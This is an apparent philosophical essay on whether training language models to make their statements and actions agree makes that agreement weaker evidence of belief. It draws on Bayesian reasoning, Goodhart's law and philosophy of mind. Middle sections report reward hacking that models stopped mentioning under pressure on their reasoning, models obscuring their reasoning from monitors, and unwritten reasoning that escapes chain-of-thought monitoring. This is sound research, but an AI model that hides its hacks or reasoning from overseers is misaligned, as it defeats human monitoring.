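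False morels are poisonous spring mushrooms that Finnish cooks boil and eat. Medical texts warn against them, but some cookbooks include them. Suppose a model, when asked, says that false morels are too dangerous to eat. In a separate conversation, a user asks for a recipe using the contents of a foraging basket, which include false morels, and the model leaves them out. Perhaps a belief that they are dangerous produced both responses, or perhaps the model learned the warning and the recipe separately and they happen to match.

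The argument has two premises:

- An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.
- Training for agreement makes agreement very probable whether or not the model has the belief.

If both are true, agreement after such training gives little support to the hypothesis that the model has the belief.

The premise about support follows from Bayes' theorem. Write B for the hypothesis that the model has the belief and A for the observation that its statement and action agree. Then

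$$\frac{P(B\mid A)}{P(\neg B\mid A)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(\neg B)}\times\frac{P(A\mid B)}{P(A\mid\neg B)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 3, the observation triples the odds of belief, and if it is 1, the observation leaves them unchanged.

As a hypothetical example of how much training can matter, suppose an observer initially gives the belief a probability of 0.20. Before training, agreement has a probability of 0.9 if the model has the belief and 0.3 if it doesn't, so seeing agreement raises the probability of belief to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 0.43. After training, the two probabilities of agreement are 0.98 and 0.95, so seeing agreement raises the probability of belief only to 0.196/(0.196 + 0.76), or 0.205.

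| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of agreement with the belief | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Probability of agreement without it | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 3 | 1.03 |
| Probability of belief after agreement | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood ratio of disagreement | 1/7 | 2/5 |
| Probability of belief after disagreement | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The overall rate of agreement rises from 42% to about 96%, but agreement now barely changes the observer's mind.

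Repeating the test is less informative after training. Before training, two agreements in a row would raise the probability of belief to 0.69. After training, it would take 45 in a row to raise it above 0.50, assuming the tests are independent. They probably aren't, because a model that has learned to match its answers about one mushroom without any belief is likely to do the same for the next.

Training for agreement removes evidence for belief without providing evidence against it. When the trained model's statements and actions agree, the probability of belief is still slightly above 0.20, so the observer knows about as much as before the test.

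Disagreement also becomes less informative in this example. Before training, a model without the belief disagreed with itself seven times as often as a model with it, but after training only two and a half times as often. Different numbers could give the opposite result. If training had raised agreement to 0.999 in models with the belief and 0.95 in models without it, the likelihood ratio of disagreement would be 1/50, and a single disagreement would be stronger evidence against the belief than before.

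The calculation also assumes the observer knows about the training. Someone who didn't know would still use 0.9 and 0.3 and wrongly get 0.43. Anyone who wants to treat a model's consistency as evidence therefore needs to know what its developer rewarded.

The premise about training is more open to dispute. It assumes that a model could agree with itself perfectly and still lack the belief, which some philosophers deny. The calculation also assumes that training doesn't create the belief. The figure of 0.95 depends on the kind of agreement, too. It seems reasonable for trivial agreement. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 1 to every problem, for example, that was no sign that it believed the solution was 1. Detailed agreement is harder to explain without belief. The coin biases that Llama stated after Self-CTRL roughly matched its own flips, so some information must connect the two. That connection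 may not be a belief, but it rules out many of the simplest alternatives.

### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a closely related difficulty, which they call the *gaming problem*, in an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that York University's news site YFile (2023) also carries. The essay is about sentience, the capacity to feel, but the reasoning applies to belief too.

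Scientists who study animal minds look for *markers*, which are behaviours or bodily responses that are evidence of sentience. One marker of pain is nursing a wound. Another is giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus, but only once the stimulus is severe enough. In people, a report of fear is also a marker. In 2022, Google's language model LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it was afraid of being turned off. Andrews and Birch argue that this report had lost its usual value as evidence. LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of human text, which contains a lot of information about what descriptions of feelings people find believable. It could therefore have produced a convincing description without feeling anything or intending to deceive.

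*Testing for Sentience in AI* (Birch, 2024) states that any method based on markers assumes the whole set of markers is much more likely to occur with sentience than without it. A single marker can mislead, so researchers who work with animals look for many different ones. This precaution fails if a system has information about all the criteria, because it could then produce the whole set without being sentient.

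Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) make a similar argument about mimicry and illustrate it with butterflies. The monarch's wing pattern warns predators that it is poisonous, and the viceroy has a similar pattern but, in the traditional account, no poison. That account is wrong. In 1991, the biologists David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported that birds found viceroys about as distasteful as monarchs. The correction makes the example better, because it shows that biologists couldn't tell from the resemblance alone whether viceroys were distasteful. In the same way, a model that has learned to produce a marker of belief may or may not have the belief.

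### Imitation and direct optimisation

Andrews and Birch are mainly concerned with imitation. A model that learns to continue human text reproduces the markers in that text as a by-product, and it can copy only what the text contains. The text includes people's warnings about mushrooms and their recipes. But a document rarely shows both what a person said last week and what they did today, and training to predict text does not compare a model's responses in two separate conversations.

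This may be why statements and actions so often disagreed after ordinary training, as in the personality tests. Coherent self-descriptions had become easy to produce, but matching behaviour was still hard to achieve, so a test of agreement was useful.

Consistency training optimises this agreement directly, so the model needs no human example to copy, and the reward keeps pushing agreement up after it exceeds what people achieve. *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024) defines a mimic as something with a superficial feature that evolution or a designer has selected to resemble a feature of something else. Trainers could raise a consistency score φ without any such resemblance, even in a system that had never seen human text, using any strategy that makes the outputs match. The model also needs no information about what observers look for, because the trainers have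 already written that criterion into the reward.

One of Andrews and Birch's examples is closer to training for agreement. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that shows pained facial expressions under pressure, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. The designers chose the marker and built a machine to produce it, but they also know how the machine turns pressure into an expression and that pain plays no part in it. Trainers who reward agreement know what they rewarded but usually don't know how the network achieves it, so they have less reason to rule out belief in the model than the designers have to rule out pain in the robot.

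### Goodhart's law and Clever Hans

The economist Charles Goodhart described a general form of this problem in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* is the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. A school that teaches to the test can raise its marks without teaching children more, so the marks become a worse measure of what the children know.

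Training to improve a measure often makes it less informative, but not always. A runner who trains for a faster 10-kilometre time also gets fitter, and the time remains a good measure of fitness because there is no easier way to improve it. Agreement would likewise remain good evidence of belief if models could reach it only by forming beliefs. The earlier experiments show that models can reach some kinds of agreement more easily, through vague rules or uniform answers, for example.

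An animal can also learn to produce a marker without having the ability it is supposed to indicate. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had rewarded him for correct answers and sincerely thought he could do arithmetic. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people made slight, involuntary movements as he reached the right number. Under the usual conditions, he would have given the right answer whether or not he could add, so his success was poor evidence of arithmetic. Pfungst's tests were better evidence because a horse that could add would have passed them.

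The risk of gaming depends on how a marker came about, and it can arise in animals as well as machines. Andrews and Birch write that gaming is not a concern with animals, because octopuses and crabs have not used human data to learn what persuades people. This is reasonable for octopuses and crabs, but the horse Clever Hans, who also had no human text to imitate, had a trainer who rewarded him for the marker.

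### Evolution and upbringing

People learn to be consistent too. Parents scold children for saying one thing and doing another, and adults lose friends over it. Evolution presumably favoured animals whose perceptions and movements fit together. If rewarding agreement makes it useless as evidence, then agreement between a person's words and actions should be useless too, yet people rely on it.

The comparison with evolution is weaker than it seems because natural selection doesn't reward agreement for its own sake. A squirrel eats when it digs where it buried its nuts. Its memory and its digging agree because both match the nuts' location. A squirrel that remembered the wrong tree and dug there would be consistent but find no food. But in training, two outputs that agree on a falsehood still get a perfect consistency score. Evolution leaves fewer ways to achieve agreement without an internal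 state that tracks the world. Trainers can reduce this difference by also rewarding accuracy, as Rodriguez and colleagues did in FLORA with labelled answers.

Upbringing is a better comparison, since people do reward each other for agreement itself. But they also discount agreement when the reward for it is strong. An interviewer learns little from a well-coached applicant's consistent answers and more from a former colleague. There is also much other evidence that people have beliefs, including the similarity of their brains and histories to one's own. If the probability that they do starts at 0.99, consistency with a likelihood ratio of 1.03 leaves it at about 0.99. If consistency were worthless as evidence, there would still be strong evidence that people have beliefs, but a case for a model's beliefs that rests mainly on consistency would fail.

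Still, the comparison shows that a marker can count as evidence of a property even if the system was rewarded for showing it. Whether it counts depends on how easily the system could have earned the reward without having the property. For language models, that will differ from one training method to another.

### Agreement that training did not reward

Trainers can reward agreement on some topics and test for it on others. Agreement on the held-out topics might seem as informative as it was before training, since the reward never applied to the model's answers there.

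Training for agreement can affect topics it did not use. In Li and colleagues' trivia experiment, much of the gain in consistency carried over to a held-out collection. If a general habit of matching answers can spread this way without belief, training also makes agreement without belief more likely on held-out topics.

Suppose that, on held-out topics, a trained model's statements and actions agree with probability 0.95 if it has the belief and 0.60 if it doesn't. Observing agreement then raises the probability that it has the belief from 0.20 to 0.28, compared with 0.21 on topics where agreement was rewarded and 0.43 before training.

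Held-out tests are more informative when they differ more from the training. Two trivia collections are so similar that the same habit may work on both. Training on quiz questions explains less well why a model would later refuse to bet on an answer it had called doubtful. The 0.60 can also be measured, for example by giving the same training to a system that nobody thinks has beliefs.

### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

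*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. This appears to have made that reasoning less useful as evidence.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

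The 61% is a fall in suspicious words, and it overstates the fall in the number of openly discussed hacks. If hacks increased in line with the features of the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The reasoning mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the later 126, a fall of 10%. Someone who read the reasoning carefully could still have seen most hacks, but to someone who only counted suspicious words, the problem would have seemed to be going away.

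Reasoning that didn't mention hacking also became weaker evidence that the solution wasn't a hack. Suppose that a fifth of solutions are hacks and that the reasoning never mentions a hack when there isn't one. A solution whose reasoning didn't mention hacking would then have a 2.7% chance of being a hack at the start of the run and an 8.3% chance by the end. An observer who still relied on the original figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

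*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that optimising written reasoning might make it a less faithful account of how models reach decisions. It also described how rewarding only a model's final outputs can indirectly change its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. The constant rate in Google's comparison run suggests that this indirect effect was small there, at least for mentions of hacking.

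The Google case is only partly analogous to training for agreement. When a model takes a shortcut and mentions it in its reasoning, its statement and action agree, but the penalty discouraged this combination. The case supports the general claim that a marker can lose its value as evidence when training rewards or penalizes it, but it doesn't show that rewarding agreement has the same effect.

### Rewards for accurate reports

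Rewards for accurate reports, such as OpenAI's reward for honest confessions, instead encourage models to provide evidence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. This reward requires neither labelled answers nor a second model to monitor the reasoning.

They measure informativeness with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For reasoning r and output y, it is

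$$I(R;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid r)}{p(y)}\right]$$

If the output is equally probable with and without the reasoning, the logarithm is zero. Stock phrases that fit every output therefore score zero, as does a model that always gives the same output. This gives the objective some protection against trivial agreement, which many of the earlier consistency scores lacked.

Bakker and Anwar tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. One model's reasoning had become compressed, another had learned to obscure its reasoning during training against a monitor, and the third had trained on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the reward also made unsafe responses easier to predict. Reasoning and output matched more closely across the experiments.

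This result is compatible with the argument from likelihood because the same training can strengthen the evidence for one hypothesis and weaken the evidence for another. Adjusting a smoke alarm until it sounds whenever there is smoke makes the sound better evidence of smoke, but gives no reason to think the alarm believes there is a fire. Similarly, rewarding informative reasoning can make a model's statements better evidence of what it will do, while making the agreement between its statements and actions weaker evidence that it has beliefs. The training can then help someone predict whether the model will produce unsafe code, even if it removes a test of what the model believes.

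### Reasoning that is not written down

A match between reasoning and action can lose some of its value as evidence even if nobody trains for it. When a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, a rationale that leads to the answer probably helped to produce it. If the model can solve the problem without writing anything, it could reach the answer first and then write a rationale that fits, so a match is likely whether or not the rationale helped to produce the answer.

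OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how this ability changes with training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing anything down, along with the *controllability* of their written reasoning, meaning how far a model can change what it writes there when instructed to. Reasoning without writing improved when the pretrained model had a lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text:

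$$\mathrm{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Some changes to the network's architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

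Developers who put no direct pressure on rationales would still face this problem, because better text prediction is a central aim of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues from several lines of evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly linked, and asks all the leading labs to publish their figures.

A better match between a model's written reasoning and its output would not necessarily reveal the reasoning it left unwritten. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three easily confused properties: whether the reasoning matches the output, whether it reflects the process that produced the output, and whether it includes all the reasoning the model needed.

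Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still rely on its written reasoning when it has the chance. How much evidence the rationale provides depends on how often the model relies on it in practice, and the model's score when it has to answer without writing isn't enough to determine that.

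## Whether training can create the pattern that belief consists in

Suppose a model warns foragers about false morels, leaves them out of recipes and tells anyone who has eaten one raw to call a doctor. On some philosophical accounts, this is most of what it takes to believe that false morels are dangerous. Training that made a model behave this way would then give it the belief, not a counterfeit of it. The argument has three premises:

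- To believe something is to be disposed to say it, draw conclusions from it and act on it across a wide range of situations.
- Training can give a model these dispositions.
- It doesn't matter how the model came to have them.

### Belief as a pattern

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an early version of the first premise in 1949. He wrote that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will say so, but will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) develops this into a general account in which each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when they want one, and feel surprised if it is gone. The more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the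 more accurate it is to say that they have the belief.

The dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. A stingy host may know about the beer but not offer it. Similarly, if a model writing a crime novel puts false morels on a poisoner's menu because the plot calls for them, the menu wouldn't count against its belief that they are dangerous.

Many people match a stereotype only in part. Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana but becomes suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. He thinks she is in between believing and not believing that her son smokes, and that once we know all her dispositions there is no further fact about what she "really" believes. Schwitzgebel (2008) takes the same view in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* of people who sincerely profess racial equality but often act otherwise.

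A model that says all children should finish school, but steers a struggling student towards a job, would also be in between believing and not believing what it says. It may be confident both when it makes the statement and when it advises the student, so being in between is different from being unsure. On this account, closing the gap between what the model says and does completes a belief it only partly had, as well as making its statements accurate.

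Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably, and in many cases, by treating it as a rational agent is a believer in the full sense. To make such predictions, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. Philosophers call this kind of view *interpretationist*.

Dennett does not count a lectern as a believer, even though it behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. We already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't improve our predictions. The same reasoning excludes some trivial agreement between a model's statements and actions. Once we know that a model answers 1 to every maths problem, attributing beliefs about the problems to it adds nothing to our predictions.

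Dennett also supports the third premise. He thinks the strategy works on people because evolution designed them to be rational, so a history of selection can't rule out belief. Schwitzgebel says outright that causal history doesn't matter, except where having a disposition depends on that history. Some functionalists disagree, because they define a mental state partly by what usually causes it. For example, seeing beer in the fridge usually causes the belief that there is beer in the fridge.

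The mimicry argument, which Schwitzgebel also helped develop, is largely consistent with this. It concerns consciousness, which underlies observable behaviour, whereas his account of belief treats that behaviour as part of the belief itself. The argument still applies in part to belief, because his stereotypes include feelings, such as surprise. A system with no conscious experience would at best be an in-between believer.

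To set this aside, Schwitzgebel proposes a second concept in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He calls it *belief\**, pronounced "belief-star", and it requires no consciousness. Roughly, a language model has the belief\* that P if:

- it consistently says P when someone asks about it directly;
- it often says P, or things that fit P, when P bears on another subject;
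- it rarely denies P or what plainly follows from it, and rarely writes as if it didn't know;
- it usually draws obvious conclusions from P when they matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P appears.

Schwitzgebel thought that the models of March 2025 had beliefs\* about well-known facts, such as the capital of France, but often fell short of having them about other things. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron, gave iron the atomic number of cobalt, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt.

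Training can address several of these conditions. Consistency fine-tuning targets the model's answers to direct questions, and deductive closure training targets the conclusions it draws. Invariance training makes answers more stable, but if it taught the model to ignore new evidence, the model could fail the last condition.

The argument from likelihood still holds if training can create beliefs, but it needs a different starting probability. Suppose the observer in the earlier example learns that this kind of training often creates the belief, and so starts at 0.60 instead of 0.20. With the same rates of agreement after training, seeing the model's statements and actions agree raises the probability only to 0.61. The observer has good reason to think the model has the belief, but nearly all of it comes from knowing about the training. A test samples only some of the dispositions that make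 up a belief, so a model can pass it and still lack the others.

### How people shape each other's minds

McGeer (2015) argues in *Mind-making practices* that people come to have recognisable minds partly because others hold them to shared norms. On her *regulative view*, talk of beliefs and desires is mainly a way of shaping minds and only secondarily a way of detecting what is already in them.

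McGeer compares this to chess. If an opponent makes a senseless move, the two players settle which of them has made a mistake. The player doesn't try to work out what strange rules the opponent is following. Similarly, people complain when someone is a hypocrite, whereas if they only wanted to predict the hypocrite, they could revise their view of what the hypocrite really believes. McGeer thinks a competent person can change either their words or their deeds to make the two agree.

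Tadeusz Zawidzki's book *Mindshaping* gives an evolutionary version of this idea. According to a review by Huebner (2013), Zawidzki thinks people became good at predicting each other mainly because imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms made them easier to interpret, not because they acquired a better theory of minds. Self-CTRL similarly made Llama's rules more useful for predicting its answers.

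One could reply that rewarding a model shapes only its behaviour. According to *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, an essay on the site Cognition and Culture, Zawidzki's theory requires the process to shape the mind and not merely behaviour. Huebner sees more continuity between shaping minds and shaping behaviour, since people also learn from rewards and punishments. If he is right, the use of rewards doesn't by itself separate a model's training from a child's upbringing, though the two differ in other ways.

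People correct each other, and they can argue about what the norms should be. In consistency training, researchers choose the score φ and the model has no way to dispute it. Even when copies of the model act as judges, as in Self-CTRL, researchers write the judges' instructions. This is a reason to doubt that the model takes part in the practice as people do, but a weak reason to deny that it has beliefs, since small children have beliefs long before they can challenge the norms.

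Human norms also cover much more than consistency training does. McGeer lists norms about what to believe given the evidence, what to want, and what to do given one's beliefs and desires. Friends enforce all of them, on every subject. Consistency training mostly enforces a narrow version of the last kind, though labelled answers can also push a model somewhat toward respecting evidence.

The largest difference is in self-correction. A squirrel that runs up a tree to escape a dog acts as a rational agent would, but it has no idea of the norms it complies with. People can state a norm, notice that they have broken it and change for that reason. McGeer thinks how someone responds to a lapse matters more than whether they ever lapse.

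A training update can change a model without the model recognising any mistake. After training, the model may revise a recipe when a user points out that the recipe contradicts the model's own warning. But a model without lasting memory will begin the next conversation unchanged, and a sycophantic model would also revise a recipe that was fine if a user objected to it. Dorsch (2025), in *Mindshaping and AI*, suggests that social robots could eventually learn to regulate themselves by norms as people do.

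A model that can't do this may still have beliefs, since McGeer accepts that we can explain the squirrel's behaviour by what it believes and wants. But the model would lack the authority people have when they speak about their own minds. The human parallel therefore shows that a believer's consistency can come from pressure from others, but current methods reproduce only part of that pressure.

### A stored state behind the pattern

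In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reject the first premise. They think a belief is a stored mental representation, with a sentence-like structure, that helps cause what a person does. A disposition can't cause an action by itself, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it.

One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples is a card-sorting experiment. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups should end up with the same pile, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference in performance by how each group represents the task. They argue that an account based on dispositions can describe this difference but can't explain it.

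They think people keep beliefs in separate *fragments*, which can contradict each other, so their account doesn't require a single stored state behind both what someone says and what they do. On their view, Geraldine believes that her son smokes marijuana and also believes that he doesn't, and different situations activate different beliefs. A model that says one thing and does another might likewise have two contradictory beliefs, if its internal states qualify as beliefs.

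Training could make a model's warnings and recipes agree about false morels by having both draw on the same stored state, or by storing matching content in two places. Either way, the model might believe that false morels are poisonous, but with two copies, new information could change only one, and the warnings and recipes could then disagree. Training could also produce agreement without any such state, as when a model gives the same vague answer about every food.

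Schwitzgebel replies that the details of human minds shouldn't settle what belief is for aliens or machines. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who say, do and feel the same things about plaid dungarees, though only Trina has the internal structure that other theories require. He thinks we would want a word for what they share, and that it would be more useful than a word that applied only to Trina. In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he says he would abandon his account if science identified the structure that constitutes a particular belief.

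This is a good argument about how to use the word "belief", but stored states still matter. If a model stores its warnings and its recipes separately, we have reason to expect them to disagree in untested situations. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because he thinks internal structure matters to the extent that it supports the dispositions.

### The look-up table and the problem of narrowness

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, however well it talks. Its warnings could agree perfectly with its recipes, even though no stored conversation affects another.

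Some philosophers would accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that on purely behavioural and interpretationist views, even a piece of solid balsa wood would have a belief if it always acted and reacted like someone with that belief. His own view also requires it to have the right experiences.

There is also the practical reply that a model could not store a response to every possible conversation. If each word could have 20 sensible continuations, there would be 20<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Dennett makes a related point about brains, which are finite but can handle an almost unlimited range of new situations, so they must use general principles. A model that handles a wide range of new conversations well must do so too.

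The reply shows that nobody could build Block's machine, but doesn't settle whether the machine would have beliefs. It also fails for narrow tasks, because a table with a few thousand entries could make each statement agree with the corresponding action on a fixed set of quiz questions, and a large model could easily memorise that many. The look-up table is therefore a realistic worry when a model's statements and actions agree only on questions like those in its training.

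Dennett's thermostat example shows why breadth matters even without memorisation. We could say that a simple thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but nothing about its internal state is specifically about heat, because the same device connected to a water tank would control the water level just as well. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can see people shivering, an ear that can hear complaints, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel. As the connections multiply, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about the temperature of that room.

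A model that has only learned to match one kind of warning to one kind of recipe is closer to the original thermostat. Its behaviour might depend only on the words "false morel". A belief that the mushroom is dangerous would be more plausible if the model also flagged a photograph of one in a basket, questioned a restaurant menu that listed it, and could explain why boiling reduces the danger.

Schwitzgebel's account allows for narrow beliefs in people, such as those of a driver who can steer into a familiar driveway but can't say how. There is no exact point at which a pattern becomes broad enough to count as belief, and he thinks where we draw the line depends on our purposes. A developer who only wants a safe recipe service may be content to say that the model believes false morels are dangerous. Someone who plans to rely on the model for medical advice should want a much broader pattern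 before saying so.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Between dispositions and stored states, there is room for a test that uses both. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four standards for treating something inside a language model as a representation of what it believes:

- *accuracy*: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed;
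- *coherence*: it respects logic and probability, so that confidence in a claim and in its negation add up to 1;
- *uniformity*: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects;
- *use*: the model's outputs depend on it.

A model can meet each standard to some degree. Consistency training acts most directly on coherence, though usually only a small part of it.

| Training | What it does for accuracy | What it makes coherent |
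|---|---|---|
| Reward for task results | Improves it where good results require it | Nothing directly |
| Checks on rationales | Improves it if the reward also covers the answer | Reasoning and action in one response |
| Generator-validator training | Improves it reliably only with labelled answers | Answers and judgements of them |
| Majority voting | Improves it if the majority is usually right | Repeated answers to one question |
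| Deductive closure training | Improves it if the first estimates are good | Statements that imply or contradict each other |
| Self-description training | Improves it only for claims about the model itself | Descriptions and behaviour |

A model could also satisfy the coherence standard cheaply, by giving every claim and its negation a probability of 0.5.

Uniformity and use are harder to train for, because most consistency scores compare only outputs. Two models that produce the same outputs get the same score, even if only one of them represents truth in the same way across subjects. Activation consistency training acts on internal activity, but it makes that activity similar for two versions of the same question, not across subjects. Rewards for rationales that reveal a cue's effect, or that the answer depends on, come closer to the standard of use, but they apply to written reasoning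 rather than internal activity.

Training can still improve uniformity and use as a side effect. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen to predict changes in its own answers, much of the same internal activity affected both the answers and the predictions. This evidence of use came from looking inside the model, and the consistency score alone would not have revealed it.

### Changing the words or the deeds

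Suppose a model leaves false morels out of recipes but says that it cooks with any mushroom a user has picked. Training its description to fit its behaviour would teach it to say that it leaves false morels out. This looks like a gain in self-knowledge, since any new belief the model acquired would be about its own recipes. The model need not have any view about what false morels do to people.

McGeer would question whether an accurate description is enough for self-knowledge in the human sense. Someone who claims to be patient but keeps losing their temper can either correct the claim or try to become more patient. She thinks the usual remedy is to adjust one's thought and behaviour to fit the norms, not to track one's inner states more closely. A model that only learns to predict its own behaviour is more like a good observer of itself than like a person who can be held to their word.

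If the model says it leaves false morels out of its recipes but actually includes them, training the recipes to match what it says looks more like forming a commitment. Dennett describes how a statement can create a desire. A diner who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy may not have wanted anything so specific before ordering, but now has an interest in getting exactly that.

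A commitment isn't a belief about the world either. A cook may promise a nervous guest to leave out a mushroom the cook thinks is harmless. Similarly, a model could keep to its stated rule without representing false morels as dangerous.

The case is different when the statement is about the world. Suppose the model says that false morels are dangerous but includes them in its recipes. On the dispositional account, it is in between believing that they are dangerous and not believing it. Changing its recipes would move it towards believing that they are dangerous, while changing its statement would move it towards believing that they are safe. Both changes raise φ equally. So training for agreement can help to create a belief about the world, but which belief depends on whether training changes the actions or the statement, and only evidence or labelled answers can favour the true one.

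People sometimes form beliefs this way too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a 1959 experiment in which participants did a deliberately boring task, turning knobs. The researchers then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 felt uncomfortable and came to believe what they had said.

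If this is right, pressure to be consistent can create a belief even on a representational account, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the change is in what people believe. But the participants had learned nothing new about the knobs, so the match between their new belief and their words was no evidence that the task was fun.

### One case under five accounts

Suppose trainers have rewarded a model until its recipes are consistent with its warnings about false morels. The accounts of belief differ most when this consistency extends well beyond the situations covered in training.

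| Account of belief | If agreement covers only similar requests | If agreement extends to new topics, conclusions and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural dispositions (belief\*) | The model has part of the pattern and is at most in between | The model has the belief\* that false morels are dangerous |
| Dispositions including experience (Schwitzgebel) | The model is at most in between | The model has the belief if it also has the right experiences, and is otherwise in between |
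| Interpretationist (Dennett) | The model has a thermostat-like state, with little that makes it about mushrooms | The model has the belief if attributing it predicts behaviour that simpler rules don't |
| Regulative (McGeer) | The model complies with a norm in one area | We can explain the model by its beliefs, but it speaks with authority about them only if it can correct itself for reasons |
| Representational (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Agreement leaves open whether any stored belief causes it | A stored belief is more likely, but only evidence about the cause can confirm it |

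## Tests that stay informative after training

Once a model has been rewarded for making its statements and actions agree, an informative test is one where belief and trained matching predict different behaviour. Testing the model on new topics may not be enough, since much of the agreement from Self-CTRL and generator-validator training carried over to them. Animal psychologists have a similar problem with a rat they have rewarded with food for pressing a lever, because the pressing alone doesn't show whether the rat expects food.

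### Belief and habit in rats

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the press because food has so often followed pressing. In *The intentionality of animal action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the two combine rationally to produce it. If they do, the action should change when an experimenter changes either the belief or the desire.

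*Outcome devaluation* changes the desire. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual procedure:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter gives it pellets without any pressing, then injects lithium chloride, which makes it sick. Control rats get the pellets and the injection on separate days.
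3. The rat can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

The last step delivers no pellets because, if it did, the rat could learn to stop pressing just from getting something disgusting after each press. To press less without them, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Rats with moderate training press less than the controls, so they seem to combine the two. Psychologists call pressing that continues despite devaluation a *habit*.

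In 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams reported that extended training made rats keep pressing a lever for food they had since learned to avoid. During training, a rat that wants the food can look the same as one that presses from habit, and only a change in the food's value tells them apart.

### How well the overtraining effect replicates

Later experiments don't always find that extended training produces habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) cites a successful replication in animals and a failed one. In Bouton's laboratory, rats that pressed freely for long periods could form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When a 30-second tone signalled that food was available, pressing was still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses. The difference seems to depend on how predictable the food is. Rats formed a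 habit if every tone brought food, but not if only half the tones did.

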